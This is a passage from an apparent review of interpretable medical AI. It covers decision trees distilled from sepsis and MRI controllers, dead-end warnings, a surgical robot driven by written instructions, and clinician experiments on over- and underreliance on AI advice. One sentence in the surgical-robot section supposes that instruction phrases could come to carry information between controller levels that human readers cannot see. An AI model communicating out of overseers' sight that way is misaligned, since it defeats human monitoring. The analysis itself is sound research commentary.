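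Proving what will happen later is harder, because the software also needs equations for how the system responds to each action. Bastani and colleagues had such equations for a simplified version of Pong. Using the software, they found that the tree could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. They added one question at the top of the tree, then used the software to prove that the repaired tree never loses. They could not attempt this proof for the original game because they didn't have its equations. Doctors don't have complete equations for a patient with sepsis either.

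The original network did not fail on that ball near the edge, so only the copy had the fault. If a hospital runs the tree instead of the network, this mismatch doesn't matter, because the tree makes the decisions and anyone can trace them. If the hospital runs the network and shows doctors the tree, the tree is a post hoc explanation and can be wrong about the network.

### How closely the tree matches the network

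Researchers usually measure how closely the tree matches the network by the share of test states in which both choose the same action, as *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) does. Even when this share is high, the two can differ greatly over a course of treatment. If a tree agrees with a sepsis controller 98% of the time and the disagreements are independent, the two would agree on all 20 decisions in a course of treatment for only about two-thirds of patients (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67).

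Where the disagreements occur also matters. Bastani and colleagues constructed an example in which a policy that differs from the original in a single state earns nothing, while another that differs almost everywhere earns nearly the full reward. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports the reverse problem, a tree that outperformed the game-playing network it was copied from. The better performance is useful if the tree replaces the network, but it also proves that the two behave differently.

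A copy can agree perfectly with the original controller for a trivial reason. According to *ReShap* (2026), one training method produced controllers for two video games that each repeated a single action throughout the recorded runs, so any copy would match them.

Smooth control is especially difficult to copy in a decision tree. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a network balanced a pendulum with finely graded forces, but the tree copied from it had only a few force levels and switched rapidly between them. A tree copied from a propofol controller might likewise jump between infusion rates instead of adjusting them gradually, as the network would. Adding branches would make the steps smaller but would also make the tree harder to read.

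Decision trees can quickly grow too large for a person to use. Those in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* contained about 1,800 questions at a maximum depth of 15, and about 4,200 at a depth of 20. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can always trace the rules behind a single action in a deep tree, but cannot work through the whole policy unaided. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) removes branches step by step and measures the reward after each cut, so a developer can see how much each simplification reduces the reward.

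Even a small tree is readable only if the reader understands the features it uses. In the human test in *ReShap*, people followed a tree using values such as "Feature 2 = 6909.615". Someone can correctly compare that number with a threshold without learning anything about the game. A sepsis tree that used blood pressure and lactate would be far more useful to a doctor than one that used features learned by a network. A tree would explain very little about the knee controller, whose state consists entirely of such learned features.

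Medical results are less direct. *Conditional Average Treatment Effect Distillation for Hypothetical State-Intervention Targeting Under Budget Constraints* (2026) trained decision trees to copy models that decide which people should have priority for a hypothetical change in their blood glucose. The original models estimated how much each person would benefit and did not use reinforcement learning. The paper describes the overlap between the trees' decisions and those of the original models as generally high. The trees tended to give priority to people with a higher body-mass index, which fits what doctors know about diabetes. On a scale of usefulness from 0 to 1, the two copies scored 0.731 and 0.728, while a tree learned directly from the data scored 0.735. The margins of error were much larger than these differences, so training an opaque model first had no clear benefit. The trees also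 copied only a single decision, whereas errors in copying a sepsis policy could accumulate over several days.

### Explaining an action by its expected outcome

A doctor might care more about what the controller predicts will happen than about the rule behind an action. The prediction is easiest to interpret when the reward has one obvious meaning. *The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence to personalise H. pylori treatment* describes a system under development that learns from recorded treatments of a stomach infection and whether each one succeeded. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the expected reward of a treatment is its estimated chance of curing the patient. A doctor can compare this estimate with published cure rates.

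Other rewards mix several goals, and their total means little to a doctor. The reward in the OVISS study of vasopressin, for instance, included survival, blood pressure and signs of organ failure. Because such a reward is a sum, software can estimate each part separately:

Q(state, action) = Q_survival + Q_pressure + Q_organs

The parts add up correctly only if the software estimates all of them for the same policy. The table uses invented numbers to show how this might look for one patient.

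| Expected reward from | Start vasopressin now | Wait an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Blood pressure | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Organ function | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Total | 8.3 | 7.1 |

The controller recommends starting now only because of blood pressure. Its estimate of survival is slightly better if the doctor waits. She couldn't have seen this from the total alone, and she might reject the advice, since a quick rise in blood pressure doesn't guarantee that a patient will live. However, she can't tell from the table whether the estimates are right, because confounding in the records could distort any of them.

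In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) use expected outcomes to warn doctors about dangerous treatments instead of recommending the best one. They argue that this requires less information from hospital records, because the records rarely show what the ideal treatment would have achieved but do show which treatments often preceded death.

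The method looks for dead-ends, which are states from which a patient will die whatever treatment follows. One neural network learns from a reward of −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise. A second learns from a reward of +1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise, and serves as a check on the first. Later outcomes count as much as immediate ones, so the first network's value has a simple interpretation:

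−Q_D(state, treatment) = lowest achievable probability of death after that treatment

"Lowest achievable" assumes the best possible care after the treatment, so if Q_D is −0.8, the patient has at least an 80% chance of dying whatever is done next. Fatemi and colleagues prove that a policy is secure, in their sense, if its probability of choosing each treatment is never above 1 + Q_D, which is 20% here.

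Fatemi and colleagues trained the networks on intensive-care records of patients with sepsis and tested them on 2,660 patients who survived and 282 who died. The system raised a red flag when the first network's value fell below −0.25 and the second's below 0.75. A red flag therefore begins at an estimated risk of 25%, far short of certain death. They chose these thresholds to limit both false alarms and missed cases, and warn that a flag does not prove that a patient has reached a dead-end.

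Up to 48 hours before death, the system flagged 2.7% of the patients who died as having reached a dead-end, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. If these percentages refer to the whole test group, they amount to about eight patients who died and five who survived. Flags that lasted more than eight hours were more reliable, occurring in 32.6% of patients who died and 0.5% of survivors, or about 92 and 13 people. A lasting flag justifies calling a senior doctor but not stopping treatment, and Fatemi and colleagues say that nobody should use the system alone to deny a patient care.

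The records make that danger worse. Fatemi and colleagues count the last entry for a patient who died as the moment of death, even if that was when staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. The networks may therefore have learned partly to recognise patients whose care was about to end. If doctors responded to flags by giving up on patients earlier, the predictions would come true and appear to confirm the system.

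Fatemi and colleagues also report that safer treatments seemed to be available around the time of the first flag. But the same networks estimated the risk of both the actual and the alternative treatments, so this isn't independent evidence that patients could have been saved. The team had not yet tested the system at another hospital or asked clinicians to review its warnings.

### Watching what the controller does

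Developers can also record a controller's actions over many patients and look for patterns. Du and colleagues did this for the 2024 knee controller by plotting the probability that it had measured each line of k-space at each stage of the scan. Early on, it favoured low frequencies (overall shapes) along with some high ones. Later it concentrated on particular high-frequency lines (fine detail). Du and colleagues call this a "coarse-to-fine" policy.

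When the researchers changed the start of the scan to include more low-frequency lines from the centre of k-space, the AUROC fell from 0.794 to 0.743, and the controller trained for this start chose more high-frequency lines early on. This suggests that the extra central lines were largely redundant. The test is better evidence than the plot alone because it shows what happens when the sampling pattern is changed.

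Plots can also show that a controller isn't adapting to patients. Du and colleagues (2025) compared several controllers and found that one tended to choose the same few places in k-space for everyone, so a fixed pattern could probably replace it. An engineer could also compare plots from two hospitals. If the pattern changed sharply on a new scanner, she would have reason to investigate before anyone had confirmed a wrong diagnosis.

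But a plot of k-space lines doesn't explain a diagnosis. No line corresponds to the meniscus alone, and the same 32 lines could lead to "tear" in one patient and "no tear" in another, depending on the measurements and how the classifier processed them. The plots also average over many patients, so an unusual choice of lines for one patient wouldn't be visible.

In treatment, the actions are easier for a doctor to judge. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) examined a neural-network policy trained on a benchmark derived from the same kind of records as the AI Clinician. The policy gave over half of all simulated patients the highest fluid dose at some point. An intensive-care doctor could question this dosing without knowing anything about the network.

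The benchmark specifies the probability of moving between its 717 states, so Gross could calculate the policy's results exactly, without searching for patients whose treatment matched the policy. In the benchmark, 87.5% of patients survived under this policy, the highest rate any policy could achieve. Gross then removed the network's inputs one at a time to see how survival changed. The network depended mostly on how much fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. A second test, which shuffled the values of each input, ranked that variable first in 93.4% of states.

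Gross suspects that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the previous dose while making little use of the patient's condition, which the perfect score did not reveal. The shortcut did no harm in the benchmark, but it could fail at a hospital where doctors give fluid differently. The exact calculations also depend on the benchmark's accuracy. Its transition probabilities come from old hospital records, and Ji and colleagues found serious faults in a similar model when they compared it with patients' notes.

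### Instructions in words

Some controllers produce an instruction in words before they act. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a surgical robot with two levels of control. The upper level chooses an instruction in words, which may be the next task or a correction, and the lower level turns it into movements. According to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*, people can also give the robot spoken instructions, such as to grab the head of the gallbladder or move an arm slightly to the left.

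The robot learned to imitate surgeons from captioned videos of operations on pig cadavers. The videos total about 17 hours, according to heise online's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently*. Because the robot learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, it has no reward to inspect.

Kim and colleagues tested the controller on eight gallbladders it had not seen before, outside a living body. It completed the clipping and cutting stage on all eight without human help. Electronics360 reports that it was slower than a surgeon but achieved comparable results. With only eight attempts, the true success rate could be as low as about 63%, and the test did not include the bleeding and breathing of a living patient.

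The written instructions would let a surgeon see what the robot is about to do and stop it, but only if they determine how the robot moves. The lower-level controller also uses the camera image to respond to the tissue in front of it, and the steps of the operation normally follow the same order, so it could learn to recognise the next step from the image and largely ignore the instructions. The displayed instructions would then match the robot's movements while the operation went normally, but might stop matching them when something unusual happened.

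The robot's response to spoken corrections suggests that words have some influence on its movement. A more demanding test would keep the camera view the same, change only the instruction and measure how the movement changed. Researchers could also give an instruction that conflicts with the usual next step. If the robot clipped the duct after being told to withdraw, the text would be a poor guide to its behaviour. Kim and colleagues examined how much the system's main components contributed, but better performance with a language layer doesn't show that the robot follows each instruction.

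Even if it does, the words explain only part of the decision. From "clip the duct," the surgeon learns what comes next, but not why the upper level chose it or exactly where the clip will go. If such a system were trained by reinforcement learning and the reward depended only on the result of the operation, the phrases might also come to carry information between the two levels that a human reader could not see, much as a named finding in a concept bottleneck can carry hidden information.

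A language model can also describe a controller after training. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) approximates a policy with a decision tree and has a language model explain the policy's behaviour from the tree. The tree gives the language model a definite basis for its explanation, but the explanation can still be wrong if the tree differs from the policy or the text misdescribes the tree.

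### A short scan first, and an image for those flagged

Developers can also leave the controller opaque and give clinicians a readable output where they most need one. In MRI, for example, the image-less scan could serve as a first check, and the scanner could collect the rest of k-space only for people the controller flags, so that a radiologist can read their images.

Suppose 1,000 people have a short scan that measures 10% of k-space. Fifty of them (5%) have the disease. The controller detects 90% of those with the disease and correctly clears 80% of those without it. (All of these numbers are invented.) It flags 45 people with the disease and 190 without, or 235 in total. The amount of scanning, in units of one full scan, is:

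1,000 × 0.1 + 235 × 0.9 = 311.5

This is about 312 full scans instead of 1,000. The radiologist reads 235 images and can correct the 190 false alarms. Five people with the disease go home without a complete image, so nobody can re-read their scans later. The table shows how the result changes under other invented assumptions.

| Situation | Flagged | Full-scan equivalents | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
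| Original example | 235 | about 312 | 5 |
| Controller clears only 50% of healthy people | 520 | 568 | 5 |
| More sensitive setting: detects 98%, clears 60% | 429 | about 486 | 1 |
| Original accuracy, but 40% have the disease | 480 | 532 | 40 |

The scheme works best when screening for uncommon conditions. In a clinic where 40% of patients have the disease, it saves less scanning and misses eight times as many people. A hospital can miss fewer people by flagging more of them. In the third row, this prevents four missed cases but uses about 174 more full-scan equivalents. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the disease, since a missed brain haemorrhage can kill, while a missed meniscus tear may mean months of knee pain.

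These totals measure how much k-space is sampled, not how long the scan takes. They also assume the scanner can add to the lines it already has before the patient moves or leaves. Du and colleagues estimated the time needed to start again in a related case, where one controller detects a ligament injury and a second grades it. If the scan restarted for the second controller, it would take 30 seconds in total, compared with 16 seconds for a single controller that does both. A patient who had to return another day would lose far more time.

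The hospital would still need to know how many cases it was missing. It could complete the scan for a random tenth of the people the controller cleared. In the original example, that means completing the scan for about 77 more people, which adds 69 full-scan equivalents and brings the total to about 380. This check would find an average of only one missed case for every 2,000 people screened, so a small hospital might need years to notice that the controller had become less accurate. Several hospitals could notice sooner by pooling their results, provided they used the same controller on similar scanners.

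## Experiments on whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

Arguments for readable outputs as a safeguard assume that clinicians will catch more errors if they have something to inspect. For example, a complete scan of a flagged patient prevents a false alarm only if the radiologist who reads it overrules the controller. Researchers test this assumption by giving clinicians cases with known answers, adding AI advice that is sometimes wrong, and varying what appears beside the advice.

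### Measuring how much clinicians rely on advice

In the final-error formula, overreliance (following wrong advice) lowers *c*, the share of the AI's errors that the clinician catches. Underreliance (rejecting correct advice) raises *w*, the share of the AI's correct answers that the clinician overturns. An explanation that works as a check should raise *c* without raising *w*.

Overall accuracy can't show whether an explanation helps doctors catch an AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a doctor follows it 85% of the time whether it is right or wrong. She accepts 17 of its 20 wrong answers and rejects 12 of its right ones, so she makes 29 errors. If an explanation persuades her to follow the AI 95% of the time, she accepts 19 wrong answers and rejects four right ones, so she makes 23 errors. Her accuracy improves, but she catches one of the AI's mistakes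 instead of three. Experimenters therefore have to score the cases with right and wrong advice separately. They also need a group that receives the AI's answer without an explanation, because a comparison with unaided doctors mixes the effect of the explanation with that of the answer.

Drug doses often have no agreed right answer, but researchers can still measure how far a doctor moves towards the advice:

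weight of advice = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (recommended dose − first dose)

A doctor who planned to give 250 ml of fluid, saw a recommendation of 500 ml and gave 400 ml moved 60% of the way to the recommendation, which is a weight of advice of 0.6. This measures influence rather than benefit, since 500 ml may have been the wrong amount.

### Heat maps beside biased advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians recognise a faulty model. The participants were 457 US hospital clinicians, including doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and assessed them for signs of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the AI advice they received came from deliberately biased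 models, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw explanations in the form of heat maps, which for the biased models highlighted parts of the X-ray irrelevant to the diagnosis.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Ordinary advice raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps. Biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with heat maps. The heat maps reduced the loss by about two points, but the 95% confidence interval (−2.7 to 7.2) is compatible with no benefit. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* also concludes from earlier imaging experiments that explanations did not help physicians identify biased models.

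An auditor with hundreds of these maps could have spotted the problem more easily than a clinician with nine cases. The maps were also unfamiliar to the clinicians, and their technical faults are a good reason not to infer too much from one odd highlight.

### Sepsis doses on a screen and at a mannequin

In their 2023 experiment with the AI Clinician, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues had 86 intensive-care doctors prescribe fluid and vasopressors on a computer for 16 patients each. For some patients, the doctors saw only the clinical data. For others, they also saw the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI's recommended doses, or the AI's recommended doses with a simple display of the variables that most influenced them.

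The AI's recommendations changed the prescriptions significantly, but adding the explanation did not increase their influence. How useful doctors said the explanations were did not correlate with how much the explanations affected their prescriptions. The experiment can't show whether the new doses were better, because nobody knows the right dose for these patients.

Later experiments addressed that problem by testing whether doctors could recognise advice that other doctors considered unsafe. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), 19 intensive-care physicians each assessed six simulated patients with sepsis in a hospital's simulation suite. They examined a mannequin and the patient's data. An experimenter playing the bedside nurse then asked what fluid and vasopressor doses to give for the next hour. After that, the physicians saw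 a safe or unsafe AI recommendation with several kinds of explanation. In a pilot, other doctors had agreed with 93% of these safety ratings.

Physicians paid more attention to unsafe recommendations than to safe ones, but they did not look more at the explanations for the unsafe ones. This is probably because an intensive-care doctor can judge a dose against the patient's condition without an explanation.

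### Marking the place on the scan

A box around a suspected abnormality gives the doctor something to check in the patient's image. Gaube and colleagues (2023) gave physicians chest X-rays with advice that was always correct and was labelled as coming from either an AI or a human radiologist. Some of the X-rays were marked to show the finding. Physicians were most accurate when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI and the X-ray was marked. According to *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, a report by the trade publication AuntMinnieEurope, doctors in internal and emergency medicine may benefit most from such software.

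The label made little difference to how the physicians rated the advice, and the researchers found no convincing evidence of algorithm aversion. This weakens Hatherley and colleagues' argument that doctors will reject an accurate system because it is an algorithm, at least for advice on X-rays. All the advice was correct, so the experiment couldn't detect overreliance.

In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster and colleagues (2024) tested 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, on eight chest X-rays each. A simulated AI gave advice, some of it wrong, and explained it by either marking the important part of the X-ray or showing similar images from earlier cases. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with marks and 85.3% with similar images. When it was wrong, they were right 23.6% of the time with marks and 26.1% with similar images.

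Physicians were thus 7.5 points more accurate with marks than with similar images when the AI was right, and 2.5 points less accurate when it was wrong. If those differences held in practice, marks would give better overall accuracy for any AI that was right more than a quarter of the time. Physicians also spent less time considering the advice with marks, which is a drawback if they accept wrong answers quickly too. With either display, they failed to correct most of the AI's errors, and comparing two kinds of explanation can't show that either is better than none.

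*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison with brain scans. Its 125 participants from ten countries looked for bleeding inside the skull in 50 CT scans. They read each scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with a plain prediction and once with a prediction and marks on the scan. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) evidently summarises the same trial, as published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The participants were 50 radiologists and 75 less specialised readers, including other physicians and medical trainees. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

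Gaube and colleagues found that rejecting right advice did more damage than accepting wrong advice, perhaps partly because there was more right advice to reject. With 40 right predictions and ten wrong ones, a reader who rejects 10% of the right ones makes four errors, as many as a reader who accepts 40% of the wrong ones. Marks led readers to reject right advice less often and improved their performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

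When the marked advice was correct, the odds of a right diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). A reader who is right 80% of the time unaided would then be right about 88% of the time. Because the comparison is with no AI, this improvement combines the benefit of the marks with that of the prediction. Readers were also more confident with correct marked advice than without AI, but their reading time fell by only 1.8 seconds, which could have been due to chance.

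These results are good evidence that marks can lower *w*, but weaker evidence that they raise *c*. A mark around a harmless calcification could help a radiologist dismiss a false alarm. But if the AI misses a bleed and answers "no bleeding", it has nothing to mark, and the radiologist has to find the bleed herself.

### Named features and stored examples

Dermatologists diagnose melanoma partly from recognised visual features, so an AI can name those features and show where they are. Chanda and colleagues built such a system. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) reports that it made dermatologists more confident and more trusting than an AI without explanations did. That is a doubtful benefit by itself, because a doctor can become more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

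*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) later found a small improvement in accuracy with explanations. In the experiment, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 magnified images of melanomas and harmless moles. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of melanomas and moles they identified correctly, was 79.9% with AI support but no explanations and 82.7% with explanations. Performance improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

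A gain of 2.8 points amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist. The dermatologists also diagnosed the images with plain AI first and then again with explanations, so seeing them a second time may have contributed to the gain. Eye tracking showed that they fixed their gaze on more points when they disagreed with the system or when the lesion was complex, which suggests that checking an explanation takes effort in the cases where it matters most.

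Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), studied how ten sonographers estimated the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. Seeing an AI model's estimates reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations that compared the image with stored prototypes reduced it further to 14.3 days, but this second improvement was not statistically significant, and some sonographers did worse with the explanations than without them. A hospital therefore could not assume that such explanations would help every clinician, even if they reduced the average error.

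### Written explanations in dermatology

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared written explanations, the easiest kind to read, with other displays in two experiments. *Nature Medicine* published the work on August 4, 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

Participants saw an AI's prediction with a confidence score, and some also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images. In the first experiment, 623 members of the public decided whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. The table gives the percentage-point change in participants' accuracy after they saw the AI's advice.

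| Shown with the prediction | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Each addition made participants follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Written explanations gave the best overall result only because the AI was usually right. If it had been right half the time and the other figures had stayed the same, accuracy would have fallen by about 3.9 points with written explanations and 3.0 with the confidence score alone. When the AI was right, participants followed poor written explanations more readily than poor heat maps or similar images, so they were not judging the explanations by their quality.

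In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin photographs. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was largest with the plain prediction (about 26 points) and smallest with written explanations (about 18). Zewe therefore reports in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best without an explanation. But the confidence interval for the 8.1-point difference ran from 4.4 points in favour of written explanations to 20.7 points in favour of the plain prediction, so the experiment doesn't establish which was better.

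Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the physicians, since they could compare an explanation with what they already knew. Another possible reason is that their accuracy was low to begin with. A doctor who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice, but her score stays the same.

The same problem affects Xu and colleagues' count of "deferential" participants, those who were right only when the AI was. Each physician received wrong advice on an average of 2.5 cases. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 74% chance of getting all of those cases wrong (0.885^2.5 ≈ 0.74), and would then count as deferential. Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students, and a larger share of them counted as deferential. This supports a protective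 effect of expertise, but it doesn't show that the physicians were immune to wrong advice.

Physicians became significantly more confident only with heat maps or written explanations, neither of which made them more accurate than the plain prediction did. But with written explanations, their confidence also matched their accuracy better, and the correlation between the two was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. This could help a doctor decide when to ask a dermatologist, even if her own diagnosis doesn't improve.

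Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Showing the advice first made no difference to final accuracy, but with written explanations it raised the share of deferential physicians by 19 percentage points. However, other research suggests that diagnostic advice helps more when doctors receive it before forming a hypothesis. A doctor who commits early may protect her independent judgement but ignore a useful suggestion.

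### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite that research on timing and tested the format of the advice. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short history and a CT or MRI image. A control group worked without AI. The other groups saw GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step account leading to one diagnosis.

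| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group | Share who followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues attribute it to radiologists being better able to recognise errors in the advice. Radiologists plausibly did recognise errors better than with the list of five diagnoses, which they followed far too often when its first choice was wrong. But they accepted wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with no explanation, so the reasoning doesn't appear to have raised *c*.

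Part of the gain may have come from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it right in 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15, and one extra correct answer can account for several of the 7.2 points by which this group outperformed the diagnosis-only group. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct, but it had no significant advantage when they considered only cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong. In those cases, its group scored 94.0%, compared with 95.8% for the list and 89.6% for the diagnosis alone. This second analysis leaves out many informative cases, so it doesn't settle whether the reasoning helped beyond making the advice more accurate.

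The radiologists also seem to have paid little attention to whether the reasoning was sound. When GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis, they accepted it 90.8% of the time if its step-by-step explanation was correct and 94.0% of the time if the explanation was incorrect. They may have recognised the right diagnosis from the image, in which case the readable scan was their main check and the written reasoning added little.

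### When recoveries contradict the AI

A doctor who can't inspect a model might still learn from her patients' outcomes that it is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. Neither experiment included explanations. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

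In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, so the drug's true effectiveness was 70 − 20 = 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second.

The false label looked true because physicians gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients. At those treatment rates, about 65% of them would recover (0.89 × 70% + 0.11 × 20%), compared with 48% of the others. To discover the error, a physician had to compare the two groups separately among treated and untreated patients. But she would have left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to judge what happened without the drug.

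That explanation doesn't fit the second experiment, in which 118 physicians could give patients a drug that had no effect. Under both labels, 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave the drug to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct answer was 0 for both.

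Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI could have been reasonable. The disease was unfamiliar, the physicians knew nothing about how the AI had been tested, and doctors normally follow established classifications unless they have good reason not to. The study also had no group that saw no labels, so it is unclear how much the AI contributed to the belief that a useless drug worked. But physicians should have revised their estimates of effectiveness after 60 patients, and most did not revise them enough. London's proposal to trust opaque systems with good track records therefore requires someone to count outcomes systematically rather than rely on doctors' impressions from ordinary work.

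### Accuracy on similar past cases

Software can do this counting and show the doctor the result. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of telling people how well an AI performs. Participants made better decisions when they were given information about the AI's performance on earlier cases similar to the current one, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. Telling them its overall accuracy did not improve their decisions. The participants who decided better did not report understanding the system any better.

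The paper is about physicians' use of AI, but its abstract describes the 272 people in the experiment only as participants. The result is evidence about clinicians only if those participants were clinicians. Doctors might use such information better than laypeople because they can judge whether the earlier cases are relevant, or they might ignore it because they trust their own judgement more.

A simple version of such a signal uses the AI's record on the *k* most similar past cases:

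local reliability = (number of those cases in which the AI was right) ÷ k

Suppose a model is right 92% of the time overall but was right in only 33 of the 50 past cases most like the current one, a local reliability of 66%. If the model's confidence in its answer is 95%, the low local reliability gives the doctor reason not to take that confidence at face value. With 50 cases, the margin of error is about ±13 points. Using 500 cases would reduce it to about ±4, but many of the added cases would resemble the patient less closely.

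This is the kind of track record London wants, limited to patients similar to the one being treated. It requires a good measure of similarity and past cases with confirmed diagnoses, but not a readable model. A hospital that has just installed a system has no local cases, and there may never be enough similar cases for patients with rare diseases.

The image-less knee controller could also display such a figure. Its developers could find past patients whose k-space data had similar features and report how often the controller had been right about them. If those patients had complete scans, the radiologist could look at them. But without an image of the current patient's knee, she couldn't tell whether it really resembled theirs.

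Training could serve a similar purpose. *Do as AI say*, an earlier experiment on physicians' responses to AI advice, suggests a calibration phase in which doctors work through a library of test cases that show a system's strengths and weaknesses. A doctor might then remember that the system does badly on a certain kind of X-ray. It is still unclear which cases such a library should contain or how long the lesson would last.

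### Vignettes, real wards and missing images

Most of these clinicians worked at a computer, knew they were taking part in an experiment and could not harm a patient. Xu and colleagues' physicians diagnosed skin diseases from photographs without the patient's age or history, which they would have in a clinic. On a ward, a doctor might check advice more carefully because a mistake could hurt someone, or less carefully because other patients are waiting.

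The experiments were also short. Participants saw between 6 and 60 cases, too few to show how their reliance would change over months of use. In several experiments, between a sixth and a quarter of the AI's answers were wrong. A radiologist who uses a more accurate product may see an error only once in a hundred cases, and after dozens of correct answers she may stop checking for errors. High error rates in an experiment could therefore make doctors more vigilant than they would be at work.

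Even with those error rates, the evidence about wrong advice comes from few decisions. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, the 30% figure for step-by-step reasoning comes from 23 radiologists and four wrong diagnoses. The figure could be quite different with other cases if one of those four was unusually easy to recognise as wrong. A test of overreliance needs many varied errors, and an experiment that reproduces the AI's normal performance includes few.

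The explanations were mostly heat maps, marks, lists of variables, similar images and text. None of the experiments tested De Fauw and colleagues' tissue map or Koh and colleagues' correctable findings. Neither design can therefore be judged by the failure of heat maps to expose biased advice or by the benefit of marks in the brain-scan trial.

In all of the imaging experiments, clinicians could see the patient's image whether or not they received an explanation. The results therefore measure what an explanation adds to a readable scan, which is sometimes very little, but not what happens when a doctor has no scan to check. Researchers could test this by giving radiologists the knee controller's answer alone, the answer with an image reconstructed from the same k-space lines, or the answer with a complete scan. If the test included enough wrong answers of each kind, it would show how many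 errors the image helps radiologists catch and how many right answers it leads them to overturn.

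## Surveys and interviews on what clinicians and patients want

Doctors' ratings of the AI Clinician's explanations did not predict how much the explanations influenced them, so what people say about readability is poor evidence about safety. It is better evidence about whether doctors will adopt a system, whether patients will accept it, and what patients would want to know before consenting to its use. Even for these purposes, the answers depend heavily on how researchers ask the question.

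### Explanations at no cost

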